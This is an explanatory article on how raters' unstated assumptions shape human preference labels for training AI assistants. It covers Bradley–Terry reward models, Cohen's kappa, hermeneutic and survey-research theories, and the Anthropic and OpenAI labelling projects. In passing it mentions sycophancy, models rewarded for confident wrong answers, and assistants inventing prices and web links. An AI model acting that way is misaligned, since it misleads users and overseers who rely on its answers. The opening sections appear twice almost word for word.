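# How annotators' unstated assumptions shape human feedback on AI outputs

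## How people's ratings of AI answers are collected and used

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called annotators or raters, to judge the assistants' answers. An annotator reads a prompt and one or more answers, then records which answer is better or how well a single answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Developers use these judgments to train models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to test finished models and automated graders.

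Raters work from written instructions, but no set of instructions covers every case. When the instructions leave open how much detail a helpful answer needs or who is asking, raters decide from habit or belief, often without noticing. Such a habit or belief is an unstated assumption when it determines the judgment but appears in neither the instructions nor the label.

In the first stage of training, a model learns only to predict text, so it reproduces the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased ones, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains. Developers need human judgment to correct this. A program can check a model's arithmetic and supply the right answer, but many other qualities have no such test. In the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two commercial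 models, and asks which is better. No fact settles the question, but people can still compare the poems, and most find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

### From one prompt to a trained assistant

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the developer has the model generate two answers. One is "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Lambert gives this pair in *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, where the imaginary annotator prefers the longer answer.

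The rater sees the two answers together and marks a choice. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie, so raters had to favor one answer. Lambert reports that developers usually record only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly, so a rater who found one answer slightly better leaves the same record as a rater who found it far better. This record, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good, since both answers may be wrong.

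If several raters judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for example by majority vote. The developer then uses the preference labels to train a reward model, which scores answers. Engineers typically take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs one number, and adjust the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the last step, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Raters take no part in that step. If they tended to pick the longer answer in pairs like the one about Paris, the assistant may now write long answers everywhere, even where the same raters would have wanted one word. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the assistant on the labels themselves without a separate reward model, so the raters'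 habits affect the assistant more directly.

Developers usually hire a vendor to collect ratings. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. The early weeks are used to narrow the goals, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. Outsiders rarely see the instructions. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with the methods used to collect it, which limits what outsiders can determine about the assumptions in the data.

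### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the gap between them, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88.

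Training uses the formula in reverse to infer scores from observed choices. For each labelled pair, the engineers compute the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the rater's choice and penalise the model by the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and about 2.13 if it trails by two points. The larger penalty produces a larger correction.

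The formula assumes that each answer has a single true score, the same for every rater. Raters perceive that score with some random error, so when two raters disagree, at least one of them has misperceived it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a 2026 survey, specifies that the error follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It also presents a different starting assumption, that each annotator has a private reward function that nobody observes.

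## How people's ratings of AI answers are collected and used

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called annotators or raters, to judge the assistants' answers. An annotator reads a prompt and one or more answers, then records which answer is better or how well a single answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. Developers train models on these judgments, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and also use them to test finished models and automated graders.

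Raters work from written instructions that can't cover every case. The instructions may not specify, for example, how much detail a helpful answer needs or who is asking. Raters settle such points from habit or belief, often without noticing. A habit or belief is an unstated assumption when it determines the rater's judgment but appears in neither the instructions nor the label.

After the first stage of training, a model has only learned to predict text, and it will reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased ones, as Coyne (2026) explains in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. A program can check and correct the model's arithmetic, but many other qualities have no such test, so developers need human judgment. In the introductory textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by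 two commercial models, and asks which is better. No fact settles the question, but people can still compare the poems, and picking the better of two answers is far easier than writing a good one.

### From one prompt to a trained assistant

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the developer has the model generate two answers. One is just "Paris." The other adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. Lambert gives this example in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, and the imaginary annotator prefers the longer answer.

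The rater sees the two answers together and marks a choice. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie, so raters had to favor one answer. Lambert reports that developers then usually keep only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly, so slight and strong preferences produce the same record. This record, called a preference label, consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. It doesn't show whether the chosen answer is good, since both may be wrong.

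If several raters judged the same pair, the developer combines their choices, for example by majority vote. The developer then uses the preference labels to train a reward model, which scores answers. Engineers typically take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs one number, and adjust the model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards answers that score well. Raters take no part in this last step. If they tended to pick the longer answer in pairs like the one about Paris, the assistant may now write at length everywhere, including where the same raters would have wanted one word. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the labels themselves, so the assistant learns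 the raters' habits directly from the labels.

Developers often hire a vendor to collect ratings. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers the ratings in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover corner cases and priorities. They use the early weeks to narrow the goals, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. Outsiders rarely see the instructions. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all its human preference data together with its collection methods, which limits what outsiders can learn about the assumptions in the data.

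### The Bradley–Terry formula

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. The probability depends only on the gap between them, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88.

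Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from observed choices. For each labelled pair, engineers compute the probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the other answer and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, and the larger penalty produces a larger correction to the model.

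The formula assumes that each answer has a single true score, the same for everyone, and that raters perceive it with random error. Any disagreement between raters therefore counts as error. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also describes a different starting point, in which each rater has their own reward function, which nobody observes.

Say 100 raters judge the Paris pair and 70 choose the longer answer. The formula then puts the longer answer ahead by 0.85 points, the natural logarithm of 70/30. Every rater might lean mildly towards the longer answer, picking it seven times in ten. Or 70 raters might take "helpful" to mean informative and always pick the longer answer, while 30 take it to mean "to the point" and never do. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second, no rater has the mild preference it suggests. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning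 For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on whom the developer sampled and how the training combines their choices. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, the score represents "whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using".

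Even so, Lambert calls the formula an approximation that often works well. When one answer is clearly better, raters with quite different assumptions will still choose it.

Some newer reward models write out an analysis before scoring. The one behind *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, was trained on two collections of human preferences and on synthetic safety data. Its developers cite findings that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models, but Lambert finds that they tend to score lower on tests of reward models. For the later *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), engineers added a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality. They chose this preference about length deliberately, whereas the Paris raters would have applied one without being asked.

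### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers commonly check labels by having two people judge the same items. Raw agreement, the share of items on which they match, overstates the raters' reliability because even careless raters will sometimes match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

Take two raters who each judge 100 pairs. Each picks answer A 60 times, and they agree on 70 pairs:

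| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 45 | 15 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 15 | 25 |

Suppose two annotators each pick answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and they agree in 70% of cases. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both would pick B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so chance agreement is 0.52. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 70% raw agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters and to incomplete data, and on ordered scales it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

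The gap between percent agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, grows when one verdict is much more common than the other. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers judged whether each of 200 items met a written criterion. They agreed on 94.5% of the items, but kappa was 0.82. These figures imply that the reviewers would have agreed on about 69% by chance.

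Two raters can have a high kappa without understanding the criterion as its author meant it, for example because they both assume that longer answers are more helpful. A low kappa is not always a fault either. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when raters are applying the designers' standard or establishing a fact, but not when the developer wants to learn how opinion varies across a population.

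### Four places where an unstated assumption can enter

A rater who clicks on "Paris." may have any of several reasons, and the label is identical whichever it was.

Two annotators can both follow the instruction to choose the more helpful answer and still choose differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a conference paper on the validity of preference data, that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Someone who equates help with information will favour the answer with the date and the Eiffel Tower, while someone who equates it with answering the question asked will see those details as padding.

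The prompt does not identify the person asking. A rater who pictures a child preparing a school talk on France has reason to choose the longer answer, while one who pictures someone filling in a form has reason to choose the single word. Having the person who wrote the prompt also rate the answers would remove the guesswork, but Lambert reports a worry that this encourages sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth. It is also an open question whether paid workers' choices match those of the people who eventually use the product.

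Raters' assumptions about what the model can do may affect how they judge a detail such as the year 987, which is useful only if it is right. A rater who assumes the system looks facts up may credit the extra detail, while one who assumes it produces plausible-sounding dates may prefer the answer with fewer details that could be wrong. Beliefs about the system can also be tied to surface features. According to Lambert, users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too quickly, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

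A rater who likes short answers may suspect that the company wants thorough ones, and must then decide which preference the label should reflect. Developers have taken opposite positions on this. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers, who wrote in 2022 about InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, that "we are aligning to our preferences". Anthropic's researchers wrote in the same year that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". But OpenAI's general instruction to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless still left raters to work out whether to apply company policy, their own sense of the words or their community's standards. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain low agreement between raters, though the paper does not test this. More specific questions would make clear whose view the rater should give, such as "Which best fits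 company policy?" or "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?"

### Human ratings in 2026

Language models now make many of the judgments that people once made, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in their latest models. The companies' documents confirm that people are still involved. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, without specifying how much came from people, and adds that the company may train on chats that users have rated with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation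 models are developed* names users, human trainers and researchers together as one of three main sources of data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that experienced professionals also created examples of real knowledge work for the company's latest flagship family.

Experts also have to interpret the criteria they rate against. Anthropic asked specialists to use a predefined rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) to rate how much Mythos 5.1 would help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. Two chemistry experts judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a score of zero. The experts scored scenarios they had produced themselves, so they may have differed in their experience of the model as well as in their standards.

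People also check the work of LLM judges, which are language models that rate answers in place of people. An LLM judge's prompt is much like a human rater's instructions. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, lists "level of detail" among the qualities to consider but also includes an instruction not to be swayed by length. These directions conflict for the two answers about Paris, and the judge has to resolve that somehow, as a person would.

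Researchers usually accept an AI judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), kappa between the judge and experts was 0.77 to 0.84 on three measures, within the range for pairs of the five experts. A judge with a much lower kappa can also meet this standard if people agree with each other less. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, reported a kappa of 0.52 between judge and human on one fine distinction, but kappa between two human experts was only 0.54. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared a grader with three annotators on 299 examples of possible sycophancy and found that the grader's errors were concentrated in examples where the annotators disagreed with each other.

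An LLM judge that passes a check on one kind of text may not pass on another. The judge in *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, met the test for replacing a human grader when researchers compared it with one expert on solutions written by people, but it failed on solutions written by AI. All these checks also use human labels as the reference, so a judge will score better if it has learned the unstated assumptions of the people who provided those labels.

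Human judgment enters even earlier when experts write the reference answers used for scoring. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) used such answers, with an LLM judge that scored each response from 0 to 5 by how many of the core teaching points it covered. The researchers first compared the judge with a subject expert on 100 responses and found a weighted kappa of 0.655, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones. Every model's score therefore depends on the expert's idea of what a student needs to hear, and a useful point that the expert left out as too obvious earns no credit.

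## Theories of how raters fill in what instructions leave out

An expert who leaves a point out of a reference answer because it seems too obvious may never notice that they made a decision. Philosophers and sociologists described this kind of unnoticed assumption long before anyone rated AI answers. Survey researchers found a separate problem, that some people answer questions they have no opinion on. The two problems need different remedies, and better instructions help only in some cases.

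### Gadamer on pre-judgments

*Truth and Method*, by the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer (1975), describes how a reader guesses at the meaning of a whole text as soon as some first meaning emerges, then revises the guess while reading on. Even that first meaning emerges only because the reader arrived with expectations, which Gadamer calls fore-meanings or prejudices. He uses "prejudice" in an older legal sense, for a court's provisional verdict before the final one, so a prejudice may turn out to be right. Readers inherit their prejudices from the language and traditions they live in, and can't adopt or drop them at will.

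Readers also can't examine a prejudice they haven't noticed, so something has to provoke it. Gadamer calls this "being pulled up short by the text," which happens when a passage makes no sense or its meaning conflicts with what the reader expected. He asks how readers could detect a misunderstanding if nothing contradicted it.

Rating work offers few such contradictions. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative chooses the longer answer about Paris and moves on to the next pair. On Gadamer's account, the rater could continue for months without noticing this assumption. A colleague who chose the one-word answer and explained why would provoke the rater into noticing it.

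Suppose the developer now adds a rule to prefer concise answers unless the user needs detail. The rater interprets "concise" and "needs" using the same expectations as before, because a rulebook is also a text. Gadamer still thinks some readings are better than others, since someone who keeps misreading a word will find that the passage as a whole stops making sense. A rulebook with many worked examples therefore gives raters more chances to discover a misreading than a one-line instruction does. But he also holds that self-knowledge can never be complete, so on his view no rulebook can expose every assumption.

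Gadamer's argument rests on a description of reading, mostly of historical texts, and contains no measurements. Forster criticizes Gadamer in *Gadamer's Hermeneutics* but considers a principle of pre-understanding probably correct. The principle doesn't show how often a rater's expectations change a label.

### Garfinkel's clinic coders

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1967) describes coders whose work resembled rating. They read patients' folders from a psychiatric clinic and followed written rules to record on a form what had happened to each patient. To decide whether a note fell under a given category, they relied on what they already knew about how the clinic operated, which the rules didn't mention. This made the procedure circular, because the researchers were using the codes to find out how the clinic operated. Lehn (2017), in the encyclopedia entry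 *Ethnomethodology*, draws the general lesson that rules are too generic to settle concrete cases in advance.

Writing down the knowledge that instructions leave out may not make them complete. Garfinkel had students write what people said in ordinary conversations on the left of a page, and what the speakers understood each other to be talking about on the right. In one conversation, a husband tells his wife that their son managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted. The right-hand column has to explain that the boy is four and had been too short to reach the meter until that day. When Garfinkel pressed students to make their explanations complete, they gave up, because every sentence they added needed explaining too. He concluded that common understandings "cannot possibly consist of a measured amount of shared agreement".

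An annotation manual can't define every term it uses. It might define "concise" in terms of unnecessary detail, and unnecessary detail in terms of what a typical user already knows. At some point the author stops defining terms and relies on the rater to understand them.

Garfinkel's students also asked acquaintances to clarify ordinary remarks. When a student asked one woman what she meant by saying she had had a flat tire, she reacted with hostility. Like Gadamer's resisting text, the question exposed something she had taken for granted, but she didn't welcome it.

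Olszewski, Macey and Lindstrom (2006), in *The practical work of an ethnomethodological inquiry*, later reported similar gaps in researchers' own work: incongruities inevitably arise during coding, and researchers resolve them as they go. Garfinkel's coders knew the clinic, but a crowdworker usually knows little about the company or its users and must fill the gaps from elsewhere, perhaps from school essays or earlier labelling jobs. If Garfinkel is right, company staff and crowdworkers could therefore produce different labels from the same manual, even with high agreement within each group.

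Rules can still be useful under both theories. A rater has very little to fill in when asked "Does the answer name the capital?" but a great deal when asked "Is the answer helpful?" A developer who replaces the second question with a list of narrow ones has to decide in advance what helpfulness consists of, so the developer's own assumptions then determine judgments that previously depended on the raters' assumptions.

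### Answers with no opinion behind them

Gadamer's readers and Garfinkel's coders had some understanding of what they were reading, but many people who answer survey questions may have no view at all. The political scientist Philip Converse found signs of this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same American adults the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side twice.

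People's answers in the first round of interviews predicted their answers in the third as well as their second-round answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second round would have been the better predictor. The only plausible explanation Converse could find was that some people's opinions never changed and the rest answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse suggested that a small third group had really changed sides on those. Researchers now call an answer from someone without an opinion a non-attitude.

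Converse tested whether badly written questions explained the unstable answers by picking out people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the matching question were much more stable, although the wording was the same for everyone. Reliability therefore depends on who is answering as well as on the question. An instruction that works well when a developer tests it on engaged colleagues may produce less stable answers from raters who have never thought about the matter.

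Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is often easier than taking a position on foreign aid. They expect non-attitudes to be a greater problem when raters judge something abstract or unfamiliar, such as whether a reply is politically neutral.

People can also form a real preference while answering a question, and the psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The construction of preference* (1995) that they often do. Much of his evidence comes from preference reversals, in which people choose option A over option B but give B the higher number when they rate the two separately. If people already had these preferences, equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. A developer who collects side-by-side choices could therefore get a different ranking from one who collects separate scores, even with the same raters and AI answers.

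Constructed preferences may not last. Simon (2008) reported experiments in which people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, then returned to their starting point within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Such a preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues adopt an account from political science in which people hold many considerations about a topic and answer from whichever ones are salient at that moment. A rater who has just read three padded answers may judge the Paris pair by length, and on another day by accuracy, and both are legitimate reasons for a choice.

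### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues bring these findings together in a classification of rating data:

| Kind of response | What produced it | What they advise |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference from whatever is salient | Improve the way of asking; interpret with caution |
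| Measurement artifact | The measurement process failed, for example because the rater misunderstood the task | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, possibly a weakly formed one | Train on it, and represent differences between raters |

They propose four checks for telling these apart. A developer can show the rater the same item again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or see whether the rater takes a consistent position across items that involve the same value. Inconsistent answers suggest that the ratings reflect something other than a settled preference.

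Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are hard to tell apart because both produce unstable answers. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them by content, arguing that a routine greeting gives a rater no plausible basis for a preference, while a neutral reply to a controversial question gives several. But someone has to decide what counts as a plausible basis, and a researcher may see none in a greeting when the rater cares about its warmth.

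A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will give the same answer next month, regardless of rewording or order, and take a consistent position across items. The preference passes all four of these checks and is genuine, but it is a preference for information. Raters who read the word differently are in effect answering different questions. Psychometricians call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that one question measures different things in different people, so the average of their answers has no clear meaning.

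Consistency checks can't reveal non-invariance, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods. In differential item functioning analysis, researchers compare people from different groups who score alike on the quality as a whole and check whether their responses to a particular item still differ by group. Researchers can also ask raters in interviews what they took a word like "helpful" to mean. Gadamer's argument suggests that interviews may reveal little when a rater has never met another reading of the word.

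One objection is that a reward model could handle all this statistically, with separate parameters for each rater and each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist and that treating variation as a weak preference is often reasonable, for instance when a rater picks A over B in 75% of contexts. But they argue that the four kinds of response call for different actions, and that one noise model with extra parameters blurs the difference between an answer that contains no information and one that contains information only under a particular wording. A more basic problem for the statistical approach is that ordinary preference data seldom includes the same rater judging the same pair twice.

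### Three explanations for one 60/40 split

Suppose a large group of raters compares answers A and B, and 60% choose A. At least three different situations could produce this result. The last column of the table shows the chance that a rater would make the same choice if they saw the pair again and didn't remember their first choice.

| What lies behind the split | Share choosing A | Chance of repeating the choice |
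|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans weakly to A and picks it 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 60% hold a firm reading of the criterion that favors A, and 40% hold one that favors B | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 20% firmly prefer A, and 80% guess | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.60 |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same result in all of these situations, as with the 70/30 split over the Paris pair. Comparing raters with one another on this pair doesn't help either, because two raters picked at random will agree 52% of the time whichever row is true. Labels on many other pairs might reveal the opposed readings if the same 40% of raters kept agreeing with one another. Otherwise, the developer has to ask the same people again.

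The correct response differs in each case. If everyone leans weakly to A, 60/40 is an accurate summary and a developer can train on it. If raters hold opposed readings, the developer should split the criterion into two questions, such as which answer is more informative and which is more direct. If most raters are guessing and the rest all prefer A, the 60/40 split greatly understates the case for A. Converse's question about government and private business resembled this last case, since he estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it.

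Repeating the question once doesn't identify the guessers. Of every 100 raters in the bottom row, 60 will repeat their choice, but 40 of those will be guessers who happened to choose the same way twice. A developer who keeps only consistent raters would therefore keep 40 guessers and 20 people with a preference. After a third round, 20 of each would remain. Converse noticed that his apparently stable voters also included guessers. Distinguishing a repeat rate of 0.52 from one of 0.60 also takes roughly 300 repeated judgments at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

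Even if each rater gives the same answer every time a question is repeated, it is still unclear why raters disagree with one another. They may interpret "helpful" differently, or they may interpret it the same way but want different things from an assistant. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question in the first case and consider personalized models in the second.

### When an assumption counts as an error

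Whether a label is wrong depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2022) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive tasks. Designers of a descriptive task invite raters to apply their own beliefs because they want to record the range of views. If they want consistent labels, they use a prescriptive task, which requires raters to apply a single view from the guidelines. A rater's personal idea of what counts as rude is part of the data in a descriptive task. In a prescriptive task, it is a mistake if it conflicts with the guidelines, and a sign of a gap in them if they don't cover the case.

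Coyne also asks why a developer who disagrees with a rater should give the rater's judgment any weight. He distinguishes three roles, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. Suppose a user asks for a line from a popular song, and one answer quotes a swear word in full while the other replaces some of its letters with asterisks. A rater who assumes that printed swearing is offensive marks the answer with asterisks as less harmful.

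Under extension, raters stand in for the designers and try to choose as the designers would. If the designers would have quoted the line in full, the rater's assumption is an error and the designers have no reason to let it stand, even if the public shares the rater's view.

Under the evidence model, raters inform the designers about something that doesn't depend on the designers' own preferences. It may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, in which case expertise matters. For offensiveness, Coyne thinks the relevant evidence usually concerns what a community believes. If the developer has drawn a representative sample and asks for personal reactions, the developer needs to count a rater's dislike of swearing, however unusual it is. But if the developer asks what most people would find offensive, the same dislike could lead the rater to a wrong prediction.

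In the authority view, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". Their choices give the developer a reason to act but aren't evidence of a correct answer, so the rater who chose the asterisks wasn't wrong by any independent standard. The choice must still express a reasonable view of harm, which would rule out marking down the full quotation out of dislike for the singer.

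Coyne defends the idea that paid raters have authority over the company that pays them by comparing them to independent agencies, which governments create and then keep at a distance. He thinks this authority requires a random or representative group rather than a lone annotator, along with the consent of the designers, which he admits is seldom explicit.

The roles can also conflict within one project. A developer who wants to learn community standards defeats the purpose by removing raters who disagree with company staff. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because selecting raters for agreement with the designers, training them on worked examples and overriding their choices all destroy the independence that authority requires, though the same training is appropriate under extension. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, unless the designers themselves aim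 to follow the facts or the community's view. Evidence and authority can fit together, as they do in a jury. People may accept its verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court chose the jurors at random.

Coyne therefore recommends separate procedures for separate qualities. He would leave an assistant's tone mostly to the company, treat dosage as a factual matter, and let a representative group decide whether an assistant should take a stance on a contested election. "Helpfulness" would also have to be split, since it covers both correctness and style. The developer would still have to decide how much each quality should count when they conflict, and Coyne notes that this decision raises the same choice between the three roles.

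The authority role also makes it harder to follow the advice to exclude non-attitudes. If a developer drops the raters who guess, the remaining group may no longer represent the public, and so lose the basis of its authority. If the developer keeps them, their guesses count as public decisions. Giving those raters more time and information, as a court does for jurors, might help them form a view, but on Slovic's account the way the developer presented the information would influence which view they formed.

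## What real labelling projects asked for and what their labels rewarded

Most of what outsiders know about how companies select and instruct raters comes from reports that developers published in 2022 and 2023. Two of the earliest describe how Anthropic looked for workers who wrote well and left much of the interpretation to them, while OpenAI looked for workers who agreed with its researchers and gave them detailed instructions. Anthropic also released its labels, so other researchers have been able to study what its workers rewarded.

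### Anthropic's crowdworkers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with a model on any subject they liked. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers left the meaning of helpful and harmful mostly to workers' "own intuitions", hoping that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with more checking.

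The team recruited mainly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the early data. It judged these workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges of answers. Later the team had workers review each other's conversations, and found that how well they reviewed did not reliably predict how good their own conversations were. This is some evidence against the team's guess, although the researchers considered all such measures noisy.

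When Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the same pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.26 if chance agreement is 50%. They suspected that this sample was harder than the rest of the data. Their largest reward model agreed with them slightly more often than the workers did, even though it had learned only from workers' choices. This is probably because the model averaged over many workers. If so, some of the disagreement came from individual slips or habits, not from a view that the whole crowd shared.

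The researchers had invited workers to apply their own ideas, so 63% isn't necessarily a bad result. But they also told workers that "lying isn't helpful", and the interface linked to longer instructions with worked examples. In one example, a user asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The instructions rate an invented price of $317 as terrible, a bare admission that the assistant can't search the internet as good, and the same admission with a rough estimate as better. In another, a user with a cat has just bought a dog, and the assistant replies by asking for a description of the pets. The instructions mark this reply down for being indirect, though friendly.

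The same page included instructions to check specific claims and to view web links "with great suspicion", because the model had no internet access and often made up websites. Yet workers often preferred answers containing links that didn't work. Some may never have opened the longer instructions. Others may have skipped the check to save time, since Mechanical Turk paid by the task. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged quicker conversations. Still others may have assumed that an answer with a source is better supported than one without. Only the last explanation involves an assumption about what makes an answer good.

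### OpenAI's screened labelers

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI tested candidates before hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers by quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, using 75% agreement as a rough pass mark. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. In Coyne's terms, such a test belongs to the extension role.

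OpenAI's agreement figures look better than Anthropic's, but they measure something else:

| Who was compared | Raw agreement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers | about 63% |
| OpenAI's screened labelers with one another | 72.6% |
| OpenAI's unscreened labelers with one another | 77.3% |
| Researchers with one another, in an earlier summarization project | 73% |

Anthropic compared two groups that had different knowledge of the project, while OpenAI compared people within one group, so the gap of about ten points can't be attributed to OpenAI's screening or instructions. The unscreened labelers, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors to check its results, agreed with one another more than the screened ones did. Raters evidently don't need to be selected for agreement with the researchers in order to agree with each other.

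Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to all the groups. That may include unstated assumptions that the labelers shared, which a test on people from the same vendors can't detect.

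All 19 labelers who responded to a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But labelers disagreed with each other on roughly a quarter of comparisons. They may have understood the task the same way and differed only over close calls. On Gadamer's account, each labeler may instead have found the instructions clear because they had a reading of them and had never come across a different one.

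OpenAI's instructions for its final tests covered some points that the Paris example leaves open. Labelers were to mark down overly long or rambling answers, and not to assume that "football" meant the American game. But in borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. Two labelers can both follow that rule and choose differently if one likes background detail and the other dislikes it.

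OpenAI began the project by asking labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. OpenAI also told them to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. Labelers could therefore favor a dangerous but useful answer during training and reject it in testing without changing their own beliefs.

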